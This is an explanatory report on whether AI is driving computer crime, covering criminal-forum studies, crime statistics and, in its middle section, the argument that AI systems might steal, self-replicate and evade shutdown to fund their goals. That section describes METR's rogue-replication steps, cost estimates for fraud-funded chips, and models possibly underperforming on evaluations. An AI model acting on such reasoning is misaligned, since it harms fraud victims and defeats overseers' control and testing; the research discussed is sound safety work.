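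These findings are less secure than the earlier ones. Of the 575 threads, 548 were selected using the language model's labels, and the authors had already warned that such a selection overrepresents talk about AI coding. But a separate count of product names shows mentions of Claude rising rapidly in early 2026, which supports the main result. The study had passed peer review for a workshop in June, according to the University of Edinburgh, but reviewers cannot have seen the July data.

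Hughes and colleagues end by suggesting that AI could lead to crime in a different way, by putting skilled programmers out of work, which may push some of them into crime. They think this could be AI's largest effect on crime. Forum members were increasingly afraid of losing legitimate work, and *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, from the University of Edinburgh, describes many of them as panicking about their day jobs in IT. There is not yet evidence that programmers are turning to crime for this reason. If they did, it would be an odd outcome for the argument from labour, because AI would increase crime by giving gangs more people to hire.

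### Evidence from other forums

CrimeBB consists largely of forums that anyone can join, so its members may be too unskilled to use AI well. Dupont and colleagues partly answer that objection. They studied 163 conversations from 21 forums, and about 45 per cent came from XSS and Exploit.in, two well-known sites that vet their members. The researchers judged the technical level to be high in almost a third of the conversations. Even so, they placed criminal use of AI at the "experimental curiosity stage", with a small core of innovators and a much larger group who were asking questions or doubting claims about AI. But interest among skilled users was growing. When members of Exploit.in asked for a section on AI in March 2025, the administrators created one.

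*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the dark-web forum Dread, found its AI terms in only 0.40 per cent of posts and 0.27 per cent of comments. These totals understate recent interest because the matches go back to April 2018, years before ChatGPT, and a word search misses anyone who uses AI without mentioning it. A single hacking board accounted for 62 per cent of the matches, although the other two studies found more practical use in scams. This suggests that counts of posts measure what people like to talk about, which may differ from what they do.

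The same problem affects the evidence on the other side. The technology news site DIGIT describes AI as core infrastructure for criminals and reports that the security company Group-IB counted 23,621 opening posts and 298,231 replies about AI abuse in 2025. But replies had already passed 300,000 in 2023. Steady discussion over two years could mean that criminals had come to use AI routinely, or that they kept talking about it without finding much use for it. Group-IB also sells protection against these threats, so it benefits if customers believe the first explanation.

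### Gangs that do not post

Those who expect delegated crime can reply that the researchers were looking in the wrong place. Professional gangs and state-backed hackers have the money to build tools with agents and good reason to keep them secret. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they can see little of what happens in closed groups. For example, they found hardly any first-hand discussion of deepfake fraud against companies, and suppose that more professional groups carry it out. The people behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 had no need to advertise on a forum.

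One answer is that useful methods spread. If gangs had found a way to profit from agents, somebody would be selling tools, copies or instructions. The history of the Zeus malware only partly supports this, because the group behind a later version, Gameover Zeus, kept it within a closed circle of partners.

Silence on a forum is also hard to interpret. Discussion of using AI to write articles peaked early and then declined, which Hughes and colleagues suggest happened because the methods had started to work. Silence about agents could also mean that they work. However, the article writers posted excitedly before they went quiet, and by mid-2026 nobody had seen a similar burst of posts about agents for criminal logistics. But a gang that developed its methods in a private chat group would never have posted about them on a forum.

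Internal records from criminal gangs would do much to settle the question. Tens of thousands of messages leaked in 2022 from Conti, a ransomware gang, showed that it had salaried programmers, testers and negotiators. A similar leak from 2026 or later would show whether such a gang still hires for those jobs, and how many victims each member handles. Researchers could also repeat Dupont and colleagues' study of vetted forums, which ended in July 2025, before the newest agents were available.

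Wages in the criminal market would be another test, since gangs should pay less for work that agents can do. The fall in prices for software work in 2026 may not be a sign of this, because programmers who had lost legitimate work could have caused it by competing for the same jobs. A fall in what gangs pay people to talk to victims or negotiate ransoms would be harder to explain that way, especially if the gangs' income were rising.

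## The view that AI systems may turn to crime on their own account

The third view of where computer crime is heading is that an AI system with a harmless goal may steal because theft helps to achieve that goal. No person would need to decide to commit a crime, as a gang that uses AI agents still does. The idea predates today's language models and comes from theoretical work, mostly between 2007 and 2014, on how a very capable machine would pursue whatever goal its makers gave it. People who take the idea seriously now use the size of computer crime to estimate how much money such a machine could steal.

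### The chess robot that robs a bank

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its best-known early form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". One is a drive to acquire resources.

Omohundro's favourite example was a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible. More computing power would improve its play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so the robot has a reason to get both. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) concluded that a seemingly harmless goal leads to "breaking into computers and robbing banks". The robot also has a reason to stop its owner from unplugging it, because it cannot win games while unplugged.

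The argument relies on the theory of expected utility. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. A rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by each outcome's probability. Real systems may not work this way, but Omohundro argued in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that advanced ones eventually would, because inconsistent preferences waste resources and a system that could rewrite itself would remove them. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever.

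Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games on its present hardware. With stolen money it could buy enough computing power to win 3,000, but it has a 40 per cent chance of being caught and switched off before it plays again. Stealing then gives it an expected 0.6 × 3,000, or 1,800 wins, so it steals. If the chance of being caught were 70 per cent, stealing would give it only 900 expected wins, and it would not steal. Even at 40 per cent, it would not steal if paid work could bring it enough computing power to win 2,000 games with no risk.

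The robot's calculation leaves out the harm to the bank because its utility function has no term for it. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes the problem as indifference rather than malice. But having a use for money does not make crime the best choice unless crime also pays better than honest work after allowing for the risk. Omohundro listed trade among the ways a system might get resources from others, alongside manipulation, theft and murder. He suggested that "criminal systems" might accept law-abiding goals to avoid imprisonment, and he wanted laws and enforcement for machines as well as better-designed goals.

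### Bostrom's version and its limits

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not have humane aims. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Even a machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips might keep gathering resources to recheck its count, as long as doing so didn't set back any of its goals.

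Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading. He pointed out that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, although filing one avoids trouble that would get in the way of most other goals. The example also implies an argument against machine crime, though Bostrom did not use it that way. If the authorities usually catch offenders, obeying the law helps with almost any goal, so an AI system would have a reason to obey it, at least for as long as it expected to get caught otherwise.

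His most alarming conclusions are about a superintelligence with no serious rivals. He acknowledged that an agent without an easy way to gain resources may not find the effort worthwhile, and that competition among agents of similar power complicates the argument in ways nobody fully understands. Today's AI agents have to deal with banks, police and security teams, so the argument applies much less strongly to them.

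Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) connects the argument to computer crime. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, he counted hacking among the "superpowers" an AI might use to take control of the world, partly because the AI could use it to steal hardware and money. He also included earning money through economic work. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so the book offers little evidence about whether an ordinary agent would turn to fraud.

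Critics object that a language model is nothing like the chess robot, because it learns from human writing, including much about why theft is wrong, and its developers train it to refuse harmful requests. Omohundro allowed for this, since he claimed only that the drives appear "unless explicitly counteracted". The dispute is then about how well the training works when crime would help an agent with a difficult task. In 2026, agents broke into outside companies' systems without being told to, but they were pursuing tasks that people had set them in tests. That is closer to the case of the plumber's agent, which committed fraud to help its user, than to a machine that steals to pay for its own computers.

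### How a rogue system might support itself

METR, an American non-profit that tests how much AI models can do unaided, examined the second possibility in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024). The paper sets out four steps by which copies of an AI model could come to run outside anyone's control and pay for their own operation.

1. Obtaining a copy of the model. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called its weights. The file has to reach computers that the developer does not control, because somebody steals or publishes it or because the model copies itself out.
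2. Earning money. The copies need an income, and fraud is one source.
3. Getting hardware. They rent or buy computers with AI chips and use them to run more copies, which can then earn more.
4. Avoiding shutdown. They spread across many hidden sites, so that the loss of one does not end the operation.

METR used the size of computer crime to estimate how much rogue AI agents could earn. It reckoned that they would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they won 5 per cent of the market in business email compromise. It found no decisive barrier to rogue replication on a large scale.

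Crime figures can help with this question because they show how much money victims already lose to human offenders with ordinary abilities. They don't indicate whether an AI system would want to steal, and they are too uncertain to set a firm limit. A common way to estimate worldwide losses is to multiply American losses by four, because the United States accounts for about a quarter of the world economy, and then double the result to allow for unreported losses. This method gives anything from about $50 billion to more than $500 billion a year, depending on which American figure is used.

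Growth matters more in METR's scenario than it would for an ordinary gang, because the copies spend their income on making more copies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, adds the evolutionary argument that copies which make money more efficiently or are better at avoiding detection will displace the rest. That could happen only once copying worked reliably and if the copies differed from one another, because selection could not favor one exact duplicate over another.

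### What the stolen money would buy

Victims reported roughly $3 billion in losses from business email compromise to the FBI's IC3 for 2025. A 5 per cent share, assumed here for illustration, would be $150 million. METR's figure of "hundreds of millions" therefore implies a larger market than the one in American complaints, which is reasonable, since many victims live elsewhere or never complain.

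Suppose laundering takes 40 per cent, which leaves $90 million. The rent for an AI chip depends on its type, the supplier and the length of the contract. At $2 an hour, one chip costs $17,520 a year, so the money would rent about 5,100 chips. If a large model needs eight chips to run, that is enough for about 640 copies, each of which could hold many conversations at once. The table shows the result when each assumption is changed separately, and when the three that reduce it are changed together.

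| Assumptions | Money after laundering | Chips rented for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% share, 40% laundering cost, $2 an hour | $90 million | 5,100 |
| Share of 1% | $18 million | 1,000 |
| Laundering cost of 80% | $30 million | 1,700 |
| Rent of $4 an hour | $90 million | 2,600 |
| All three of these changes together | $6 million | 170 |
| True losses twice the reported total | $180 million | 10,300 |

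The highest estimate is about sixty times the lowest. With 170 chips, a rogue system could run about 21 copies, which would be more of a nuisance than a threat to civilisation. With 10,300, it would have the computing resources of a substantial company. The calculation also overstates the offender's income, because it treats every dollar a victim loses as a dollar the offender receives, although banks sometimes freeze or recover payments.

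The share is the most doubtful assumption. If each fraud brought in $80,000, as in the earlier example of the builder and the timber merchant, $150 million would require 1,875 successful frauds a year, or about five a day. Each fraud would need an account to receive the money, and every complaint would give banks and police another chance to notice a pattern. Human gangs would also be competing for the same victims.

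Honest work has so far produced far less. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on AI agents that would pay their own costs, cites a report of an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Renting one chip for that week at $2 an hour would cost $336. The shortfall helps to explain why people who worry about rogue systems think those systems might turn to crime for income, although it may be due more to how poorly blogs pay than to how much agents can earn.

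### Tests of the separate skills

Governments and AI companies have treated self-copying as a warning sign for some years. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), earlier versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks listed autonomous replication as an ability that required safeguards. The British government's AI Security Institute built RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations, to measure the skills that self-copying requires. The tasks include getting past financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company.

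On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two leading models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The models did best at simplified versions of the early stages, obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and to keep access to those machines.

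A real attempt would require all these skills in sequence, without anyone noticing. If a system had a 60 per cent chance at each of four stages, and success at one did not affect the next, it would complete all four 13 per cent of the time. Its chances would be better if it could keep trying, and worse if its first failure attracted attention. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute thought models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It added that even a perfect score would not show that a model could copy itself across the internet, or that it would try to unprompted.

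A model could also make the results look reassuring by underperforming on purpose. The institute used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of its past tests and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming. The search could not rule out that a model had done so without stating its reasoning.

These results are a year old, and models have improved since. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argued that autonomous replication would require a model to handle tasks lasting weeks. At the time, METR's tests showed that GPT-5 could complete software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes, with a 50 per cent success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated the equivalent task length for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that it could not reliably measure longer times with its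 tasks. Sixteen hours is two working days, which is still well short of several weeks but much closer than before.

### Accounts, identities and people

In their study of criminal forums, Hughes and colleagues write that scenarios in which an AI system escapes and seizes money and computing power "seem to be science fiction". They acknowledge that a few unreleased models had escaped from closed test environments, but say that models available to the public had not shown this ability. They also suspect that the scenarios suit AI companies, because talk of an all-powerful product attracts investors and encourages rules that only large firms can afford to follow.

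The companies' interests are a reason to check their claims, but they do not make the claims false. The break-ins later in 2026 have weakened the factual part of the objection since the study came out in March. But none of the agents involved is known to have set up an independent copy of itself and paid for it with stolen money, so most of the objection still holds.

A more practical difficulty is that a rogue system would have no legal identity. Banks ask customers to identify themselves, and *Self-Sovereign Agent* acknowledges that this makes ordinary banking hard for an AI agent. It suggests the agent could instead use cryptocurrency, which some suppliers of AI models and computing power already accept. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that developers should treat access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in its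 own right, because it is a step towards acquiring computing power.

Cryptocurrency would help a rogue AI system more with spending money than with stealing it. In business email compromise, a firm normally pays from one bank account to another, so somebody must open the receiving account and convert the money to cryptocurrency. A rogue system could avoid banks by stealing cryptocurrency or demanding ransoms in it, but then losses from business email compromise would be the wrong starting point for estimating its income.

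METR replied that a system could get past basic identity checks with shell companies, and could hire people as human criminals do. Gangs already pay specialists to launder their money, often without meeting them, so a launderer might not know or care that the client was a machine. The launderer might also keep the money, though, and a system that was very good at fraud would still depend on someone else if it could not open a bank account. The computer scientist Ernest Davis made the related point, in a review of *Superintelligence* that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, that a large gain in intelligence does not necessarily bring an equally large gain in power.

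Human help could remove several of these obstacles. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* points out that a rogue system at a large AI company would have to obtain its own weights and then find specialised hardware to run them. A person who downloads a freely available model already has the weights, and can open the first accounts in their own name. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes a developer who gives up both control over an agent's copies and any share of their earnings. If a copy turned to fraud because its honest income no longer covered its computing costs, the developer would have released it without instructing it to commit a crime. With current models, an uninstructed crime seems more likely to follow such a release than an escape from a large company's servers.

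## How much computer crime has grown, and what the figures measure

People who hold any of the three views assume that computer crime has grown, and METR's estimate of what a rogue system could steal starts from reported losses, which have risen. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints to IC3, the bureau's complaint centre, in 2025. Losses in those complaints came to $20.877 billion, 26 per cent more than in 2024. But many victims never complain, and surveys show much slower growth in some offences and a fall in others.

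### Twenty-five years of complaints to the FBI

The table gives the centre's figures for selected years, taken from its reports and press releases. The last column shows losses divided by complaints, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 49,711 | $17.8 million (referred cases only) | not comparable |
| 2005 | 231,493 | $183.1 million (referred cases only) | not comparable |
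| 2007 | 206,884 | $239.1 million (referred cases only) | not comparable |
| 2009 | 336,655 | $559.7 million (referred cases only) | not comparable |
| 2011 | 314,246 | $485.3 million | $1,500 |
| 2015 | 288,012 | $1.0 billion | $3,500 |
| 2018 | 351,937 | $2.7 billion | $7,700 |
| 2020 | 791,790 | $4.2 billion | $5,300 |
| 2023 | 880,418 | $12.5 billion | $14,200 |
| 2024 | 859,532 | $16.6 billion | $19,400 |
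| 2025 | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $20,700 |

The first and last rows measure different things, so the more than thousandfold increase between them is not a reliable measure of how much losses grew. The *2001 Internet Fraud Report*, published when IC3 was still called the Internet Fraud Complaint Center (IFCC), counted losses only in the 16,775 fraud complaints that staff had passed on to police or regulators, about a third of those received. IC3 still counted this way eight years later, when it referred 146,663 of 336,655 complaints, according to its *2009 Internet Crime Report* (2010). The FBI nevertheless plots the early and recent totals on a single chart. The table omits 2010 because the chart's figure for that year, $1.1 billion, is hard to reconcile with the much lower totals that IC3 (2010) announced for 2009 and IC3 (2012) for 2011.

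The comparison is more reliable from 2011, when IC3 began to describe its total simply as the reported loss. Reported losses grew about 43-fold between 2011 and 2025. Complaints roughly tripled, and the average loss per complaint rose more than thirteenfold. American consumer prices rose by a little over 40 per cent in the same period, so inflation explains very little of the growth.

The growth was uneven. From 2018 to 2020, as the pandemic moved much of daily life online, complaints more than doubled and the average loss fell. From 2020 to 2025, complaints rose by only 27 per cent, but losses rose fivefold. In 2024, complaints fell slightly from the year before, while losses rose by a third.

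In 2025 most of the rise came from extra complaints. The FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report* gives an average loss of $19,372, and the average for 2025 was $20,699. The rise can therefore be split as follows:

- Complaints: 1,008,597 ÷ 859,532 = 1.173, a rise of about 17 per cent.
- Loss per complaint: $20,699 ÷ $19,372 = 1.069, a rise of about 7 per cent.
- Both together: 1.173 × 1.069 = 1.254, a rise of about 25 per cent.

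The FBI's figure of 26 per cent probably comes from dividing by the rounded 2024 total of $16.6 billion.

### What the average complaint hides

Few people who complain to the FBI have lost close to $20,000, the average over all complaints. About 30 per cent of complaints in 2024 (256,256) reported an actual loss, and the average loss among those was roughly $65,000. The average over all complaints can therefore rise because victims lose more or because a larger share of complaints report a loss.

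A few very large losses also pull the average up. The early reports show this because they gave the median, which is the middle loss when cases are ranked by size. IC3 put the median at $424 for 2005, when the average was nearly $1,900. By 2009 the average had doubled to about $3,800, but the median had risen only to $575. The largest losses had grown much more than the typical loss.

The losses also come overwhelmingly from fraud. The FBI attributes 85 per cent of the 2025 total to cyber-enabled fraud. Losses from investment fraud rose from $6.6 billion to $8.6 billion, which accounts for about half of the year's total increase. Reported ransomware losses were $32 million, or less than 0.2 per cent of the total. The FBI warns that this figure is artificially low because it leaves out lost business and repairs, and because some firms report an attack without giving a loss. The series is therefore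 a poor guide to the growth of hacking.

Some apparent growth comes from changes in how people fill in the FBI's complaint form. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reported that losses among people aged 60 and over rose by about 60 per cent in 2025. But complainants do not have to give their age, and the share of complaints covered by the FBI's age groups rose from about 63 per cent in 2024 to about 78 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figures would therefore have included a larger share of older victims. Losses among older people probably rose, but by less than 60 per cent.

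A second American series comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. It received about 3 million fraud reports for 2025, up from 2.6 million for 2024, according to Crowdfund Insider's *US FTC Reports $15.9 Billion in Consumer Fraud Losses in Past Year* (2026). Losses rose by about a quarter, to $15.9 billion.

Adding the FTC's $15.9 billion to the FBI's total would give nearly $37 billion, but it would count some losses twice. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* explains that the FTC's database takes in reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies. Someone who complains to both the FBI and the FTC would also appear in both totals. Because of this overlap, the similar growth in the two series is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

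Fraud losses reported to the FTC rose by 25 per cent in 2024, while the number of reports stayed about the same. The share of people reporting fraud who said they had lost money rose from 27 to 38 per cent. If the number of reports was the same, about 41 per cent more people reported a loss, so the average loss among them must have fallen by roughly a tenth. Total losses therefore seem to have risen because more people reported losing money, not because each fraud became more costly.

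### What surveys of victims show

Surveys avoid much of the reporting problem by asking a sample of the population what has happened to them, whether or not they told anyone. The Crime Survey for England and Wales interviews people aged 16 and over at home about the previous 12 months. Its estimates for fraud and computer misuse (hacking and malicious software) begin with the year to March 2017. The table uses figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), with fraud in 2017, computer misuse in 2024 and the combined totals calculated from them.

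| Year to | Fraud | Computer misuse | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | about 3.4 million | 1.8 million | about 5.2 million |
| March 2024 | 3.2 million | about 1.0 million | about 4.2 million |
| March 2025 | 4.2 million | 692,000 | 4.9 million |
| June 2026 | 4.5 million | 817,000 | 5.3 million |

Fraud is about a third more common than in 2017, and all of that increase has come since 2024. Computer misuse rose by 23 per cent in the latest year but is still 54 per cent below its 2017 level. Together, the two kinds of offence are about as common as they were nine years ago, which is not apparent from complaints to the FBI alone.

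Reports to the authorities can move in the opposite direction from crime. In the year to March 2025, the survey's estimate of fraud rose by 31 per cent, while fraud reports to Action Fraud, then the national reporting service, fell by 4 per cent. The survey's estimate of computer misuse fell by 32 per cent, while reports of it rose by 36 per cent. Action Fraud received about 299,000 fraud reports that year, or one for every 14 incidents estimated by the survey. When so few victims report, a small change in the share who do can outweigh a real change in crime. The ONS does not consider these reports a good guide to trends.

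The survey leaves out crimes against businesses, so it misses most business email compromise and ransomware. A separate government survey found that 20 per cent of British businesses had been victims of at least one cyber crime in the past year, much the same as a year earlier. The first survey may also miss some hacking because the victims don't know about it, especially if the thief copied their details from a company's database.

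The survey also measures very large losses poorly. In the year to March 2025, about 3 million frauds caused a loss. Of these, 70 per cent cost the victim less than £250, and only 1 per cent cost £10,000 or more. That is around 30,000 large frauds among some 49 million adults, so a survey of 30,000 people would pick up about 18 of them on average. If the number of large frauds doubled, the survey could easily fail to show it.

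The American and British figures could both be right. Most of the frauds in the British survey are small, and banks or shops refunded the victim in full in 70 per cent of the cases that involved a loss. People who have lost a lot of money are more likely to report to the FBI. The number of frauds in a country could stay roughly the same each year while the total stolen grew several times over, if a small number of victims lost far more. Because the two series come from different countries, comparing them cannot show how far either country has experienced both trends.

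### Whether crime grew or moved online

Ross Anderson and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, made the first systematic attempt to work out what computer crime costs. The British Ministry of Defence had asked for the study after sceptics complained that earlier estimates were exaggerated. Instead of looking for a single total, the researchers separated offences by how much computers had changed them:

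- Traditional crimes that now happen online, such as tax and welfare fraud. These cost a typical citizen a few hundred pounds, euros or dollars a year.
- Transitional crimes, such as payment card fraud, whose methods have changed a great deal. These cost a few pounds a year.
- New crimes that could not exist without the internet. These cost tens of pence.
- Platform crimes, such as running a botnet, which help other offenders and do not take money directly from victims.

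These figures cover direct losses. The researchers counted indirect losses and the cost of defence separately, because a combined total can rise even when criminals earn no more. In their best-known example, a botnet that sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners around $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion that year keeping spam out. Counting both as the cost of crime would give a figure hundreds of times larger than the criminals' takings.

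In a follow-up study, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), Anderson and colleagues found that about half of all property crime, by both number and value, now took place online. Tax and welfare fraud still cost the typical citizen a few hundred dollars or euros a year, payment fraud and similar offences cost tens, and new computer crimes cost tens of cents. Most patterns had been fairly stable for seven years, though business email compromise and cryptocurrency crime had become large enough to include.

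They argued that crime had moved online, where official figures often missed it, rather than falling as those figures seemed to show. If so, part of the growth in computer crime would have replaced burglary and theft. Part would also come from the growth of legitimate business. Payment fraud, for instance, had more than doubled in value since 2012, but people were also spending far more by card and online, and fraud made up a slightly smaller share of that spending than before.

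Later surveys support the finding about the share of crime. In the year to June 2026, fraud and computer misuse made up about 55 per cent of the 9.7 million crimes in the main British estimate, up from roughly 46 per cent of 11.2 million in the year to March 2017. This estimate does not measure exactly the same thing as the earlier finding, because it includes violence and some offline fraud. The share rose mostly because other crimes fell from about 6 million to 4.4 million, while the total for fraud and computer misuse hardly changed.

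The claim that crime moved online is harder to test. The survey did not produce estimates of fraud and computer misuse before 2017, so there is no consistent measure for the years when most of the move would have happened. Theft in England and Wales has also been falling since the mid-1990s, when very few households had an internet connection, so a move online cannot explain the early part of the fall. Anderson and colleagues have pointed out that burglars did not generally switch to stealing passwords. Better locks and car alarms may have reduced theft while online payments created new opportunities for fraud.

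Even so, the argument matters for forecasts. If much of the rise in online crime came from people moving their money and shopping onto the internet, it should slow once nearly everybody has done so, unless something else, such as cheaper labour for fraudsters, starts to drive it. A forecaster who looks only at the rising number of crimes may not expect that slowdown.

### How one answer becomes ten billion dollars

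The largest figures for computer crime usually come from surveys of how much people say they have lost. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, two researchers at Microsoft, showed in *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011) how easily such surveys go wrong. If 1,000 people are surveyed to represent a population of 200 million, each stands for 200,000 people, so one person's claim of a $50,000 loss adds $10 billion to the national total.

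Someone who reports a loss in a survey may be lying, exaggerating or remembering a loss from five years ago. Mistakes in a survey of losses do not cancel out the way they tend to in a survey about voting, because nobody can report a loss below zero. Even when the answers are accurate, the estimated total can vary widely from sample to sample, because losses are concentrated among so few people that a sample may contain several of the worst-hit victims or none. Florêncio and Herley found signs that one or two answers accounted for most of the total in many published surveys.

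"Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys" takes the first part of its title from surveys in which men report more female partners, on average, than women report male partners. In a closed population with equal numbers of men and women, the two averages have to match. Much of the gap comes from a few men who claim very large numbers. Researchers can detect this error by comparing the men's answers with the women's, but they can't check victims' reported losses the same way because fraudsters aren't surveyed about what they stole.

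INTERPOL's figure of $442 billion for worldwide fraud losses comes from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a non-profit whose members include technology and payment companies. For *Global State of Scams 2025*, the alliance surveyed about 46,000 adults in 42 countries, asked what they had lost to scams in the previous 12 months and scaled the answers up to whole populations. Some of the losses date from 2024 because the survey took place during 2025, although newspapers have described the total as the cost of fraud in 2025.

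If the sample was divided equally, it included about 1,100 people from each country. Each American would then represent roughly 240,000 adults, and one claim of $50,000 would add about $12 billion to the total unless the analysts removed it. The alliance's own results also suggest a very wide margin of error. A year earlier, it had estimated worldwide losses at $1.03 trillion. Fraud is unlikely to have fallen by more than half in a year when reported losses rose in the United States, so the change in the estimate probably has more to do with how the surveys worked.

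Another way to get a large total is to multiply reported losses to allow for victims who do not report. The FTC estimated that American consumers could have lost as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, when reported losses were $12.5 billion. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*, from the consumer website Fraud.org, says law enforcement agencies believe only 2 to 6.7 per cent of victims report their losses. Dividing $12.5 billion by 6.7 per cent gives about $187 billion, and dividing by 2 per cent gives $625 billion. Both calculations assume that unreported losses are, on average, as large as reported ones, although people who lose their savings are surely more likely to report it than people who lose $50.

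Estimates made by multiplying the FBI's total provide no separate evidence of growth. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts losses for 2025 at $148.2 billion, up 25.8 per cent from the year before. That is a little over seven times the FBI's total, which also rose by 25.8 per cent if the 2024 figure is rounded to $16.6 billion. The estimate would rise at the same rate as the FBI's total whatever number the federation multiplied by. If more victims reported their losses, both figures would rise even if there had been no more crime.

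### Why last year's figure keeps changing

Cryptocurrency payments should be easier to count because most of them appear on a public ledger, but it is hard to tell which ones are criminal. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, adds up the money received by addresses it has linked to criminals or to people under sanctions. When it identifies a new criminal address, it adds the money that address received in earlier years to the totals for those years.

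In January 2024 Chainalysis estimated that criminal cryptocurrency addresses had received $24.2 billion in 2023. A year later it raised that estimate to $46.1 billion because it had found more of that year's activity, including that of sellers who provided scam operations with services such as money laundering.

Revisions like this can change the direction of a trend. Chainalysis's first estimate for 2024, $40.9 billion, was 69 per cent higher than its first estimate for 2023 but 11 per cent lower than the revised one. Neither comparison is very useful. The first is between two incomplete counts, and the company may have been better at finding addresses when it made the later one. The second compares a new count with one that investigators have had an extra year to complete. Chainalysis expected the 2024 figure to rise above $51 billion as it identified more addresses.

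The totals also include much that is not computer crime in the usual sense. In the original estimate for 2023, $14.9 billion of the $24.2 billion went to sanctioned people, companies or countries. A change in sanctions policy can therefore change the total even if hacking and fraud stay the same.

### Which growth is well established

The best-supported claim is that Americans report losing far more money to online fraud than they did a few years ago. Better reporting could explain some of the fivefold rise in reported losses since 2020, but probably not most of it. Complaints rose by only 27 per cent. If true losses had stayed level, people with large losses would have had to become about five times more likely to complain, while everyone else remained about as likely to complain as before. The British survey is good evidence that fraud has become more common since 2024, although two years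 of increases are weak evidence of a lasting trend.

There is no comparable evidence for hacking. The survey shows much less hacking of individuals than in 2017, even after the latest rise. For businesses, the ransomware figures are too incomplete to show how losses have changed. Break-ins may well have become more damaging, but there is no reliable series from which to project their growth. The worldwide totals don't help, since their errors are larger than any plausible yearly change.

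The crime with the strongest growth still takes a lot of human work. In cryptocurrency investment fraud, a stranger wins the victim's trust and then recommends a fake trading site. It cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, about a third of all the losses they reported to the FBI. The FBI attributes most of it to gangs in Southeast Asia that rely on forced labour.

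## How much of the growth can be traced to AI

Official figures tie only a small part of the losses from computer crime to AI. The FBI began tagging complaints that mention AI in 2025, and it counted 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. That was 2.2 per cent of the year's complaints and 4.3 per cent of its losses. Total losses rose by 26 per cent from the year before, or by about 20 per cent if these complaints are left out of the 2025 total. The FBI has no count for earlier years, so these figures cannot yet show whether AI-related fraud is growing.

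### Which complaints mention AI

The table gives the FBI's figures for eight types of crime. The percentages, calculated from those figures, compare complaints that mention AI with all complaints of the same type.

| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of complaints | Losses | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
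| Fake technical support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3 million | 4.8% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| Ransomware | 16 | 0.4% | none reported | 0% |

Investment fraud accounts for about 71 per cent of the AI-related losses. The FBI describes swindlers who advertise fake investment clubs with AI-generated videos of celebrities and chief executives, and who use AI to hold thousands of conversations that each look different to the victim.

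The FBI assigns each complaint only one type of crime, so the AI-related complaints listed by type should add up to the AI-related total. They fall about 8,900 complaints and $95 million short, and the FBI does not explain why. The shares in the table may therefore be somewhat too low. Even if the whole missing $95 million belonged to investment fraud, AI-related complaints would make up only 8.4 per cent of that crime's losses.

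### Why the count could be too low or too high

Many victims cannot know that a criminal used AI. They may notice a strange-looking video, but they cannot tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote an email. Only 0.4 per cent of phishing complaints mention AI, although writing persuasive messages is one of the easiest criminal uses of it. In *FBI* (2026), the security news site SecureWorld describes the $893 million as a minimum.

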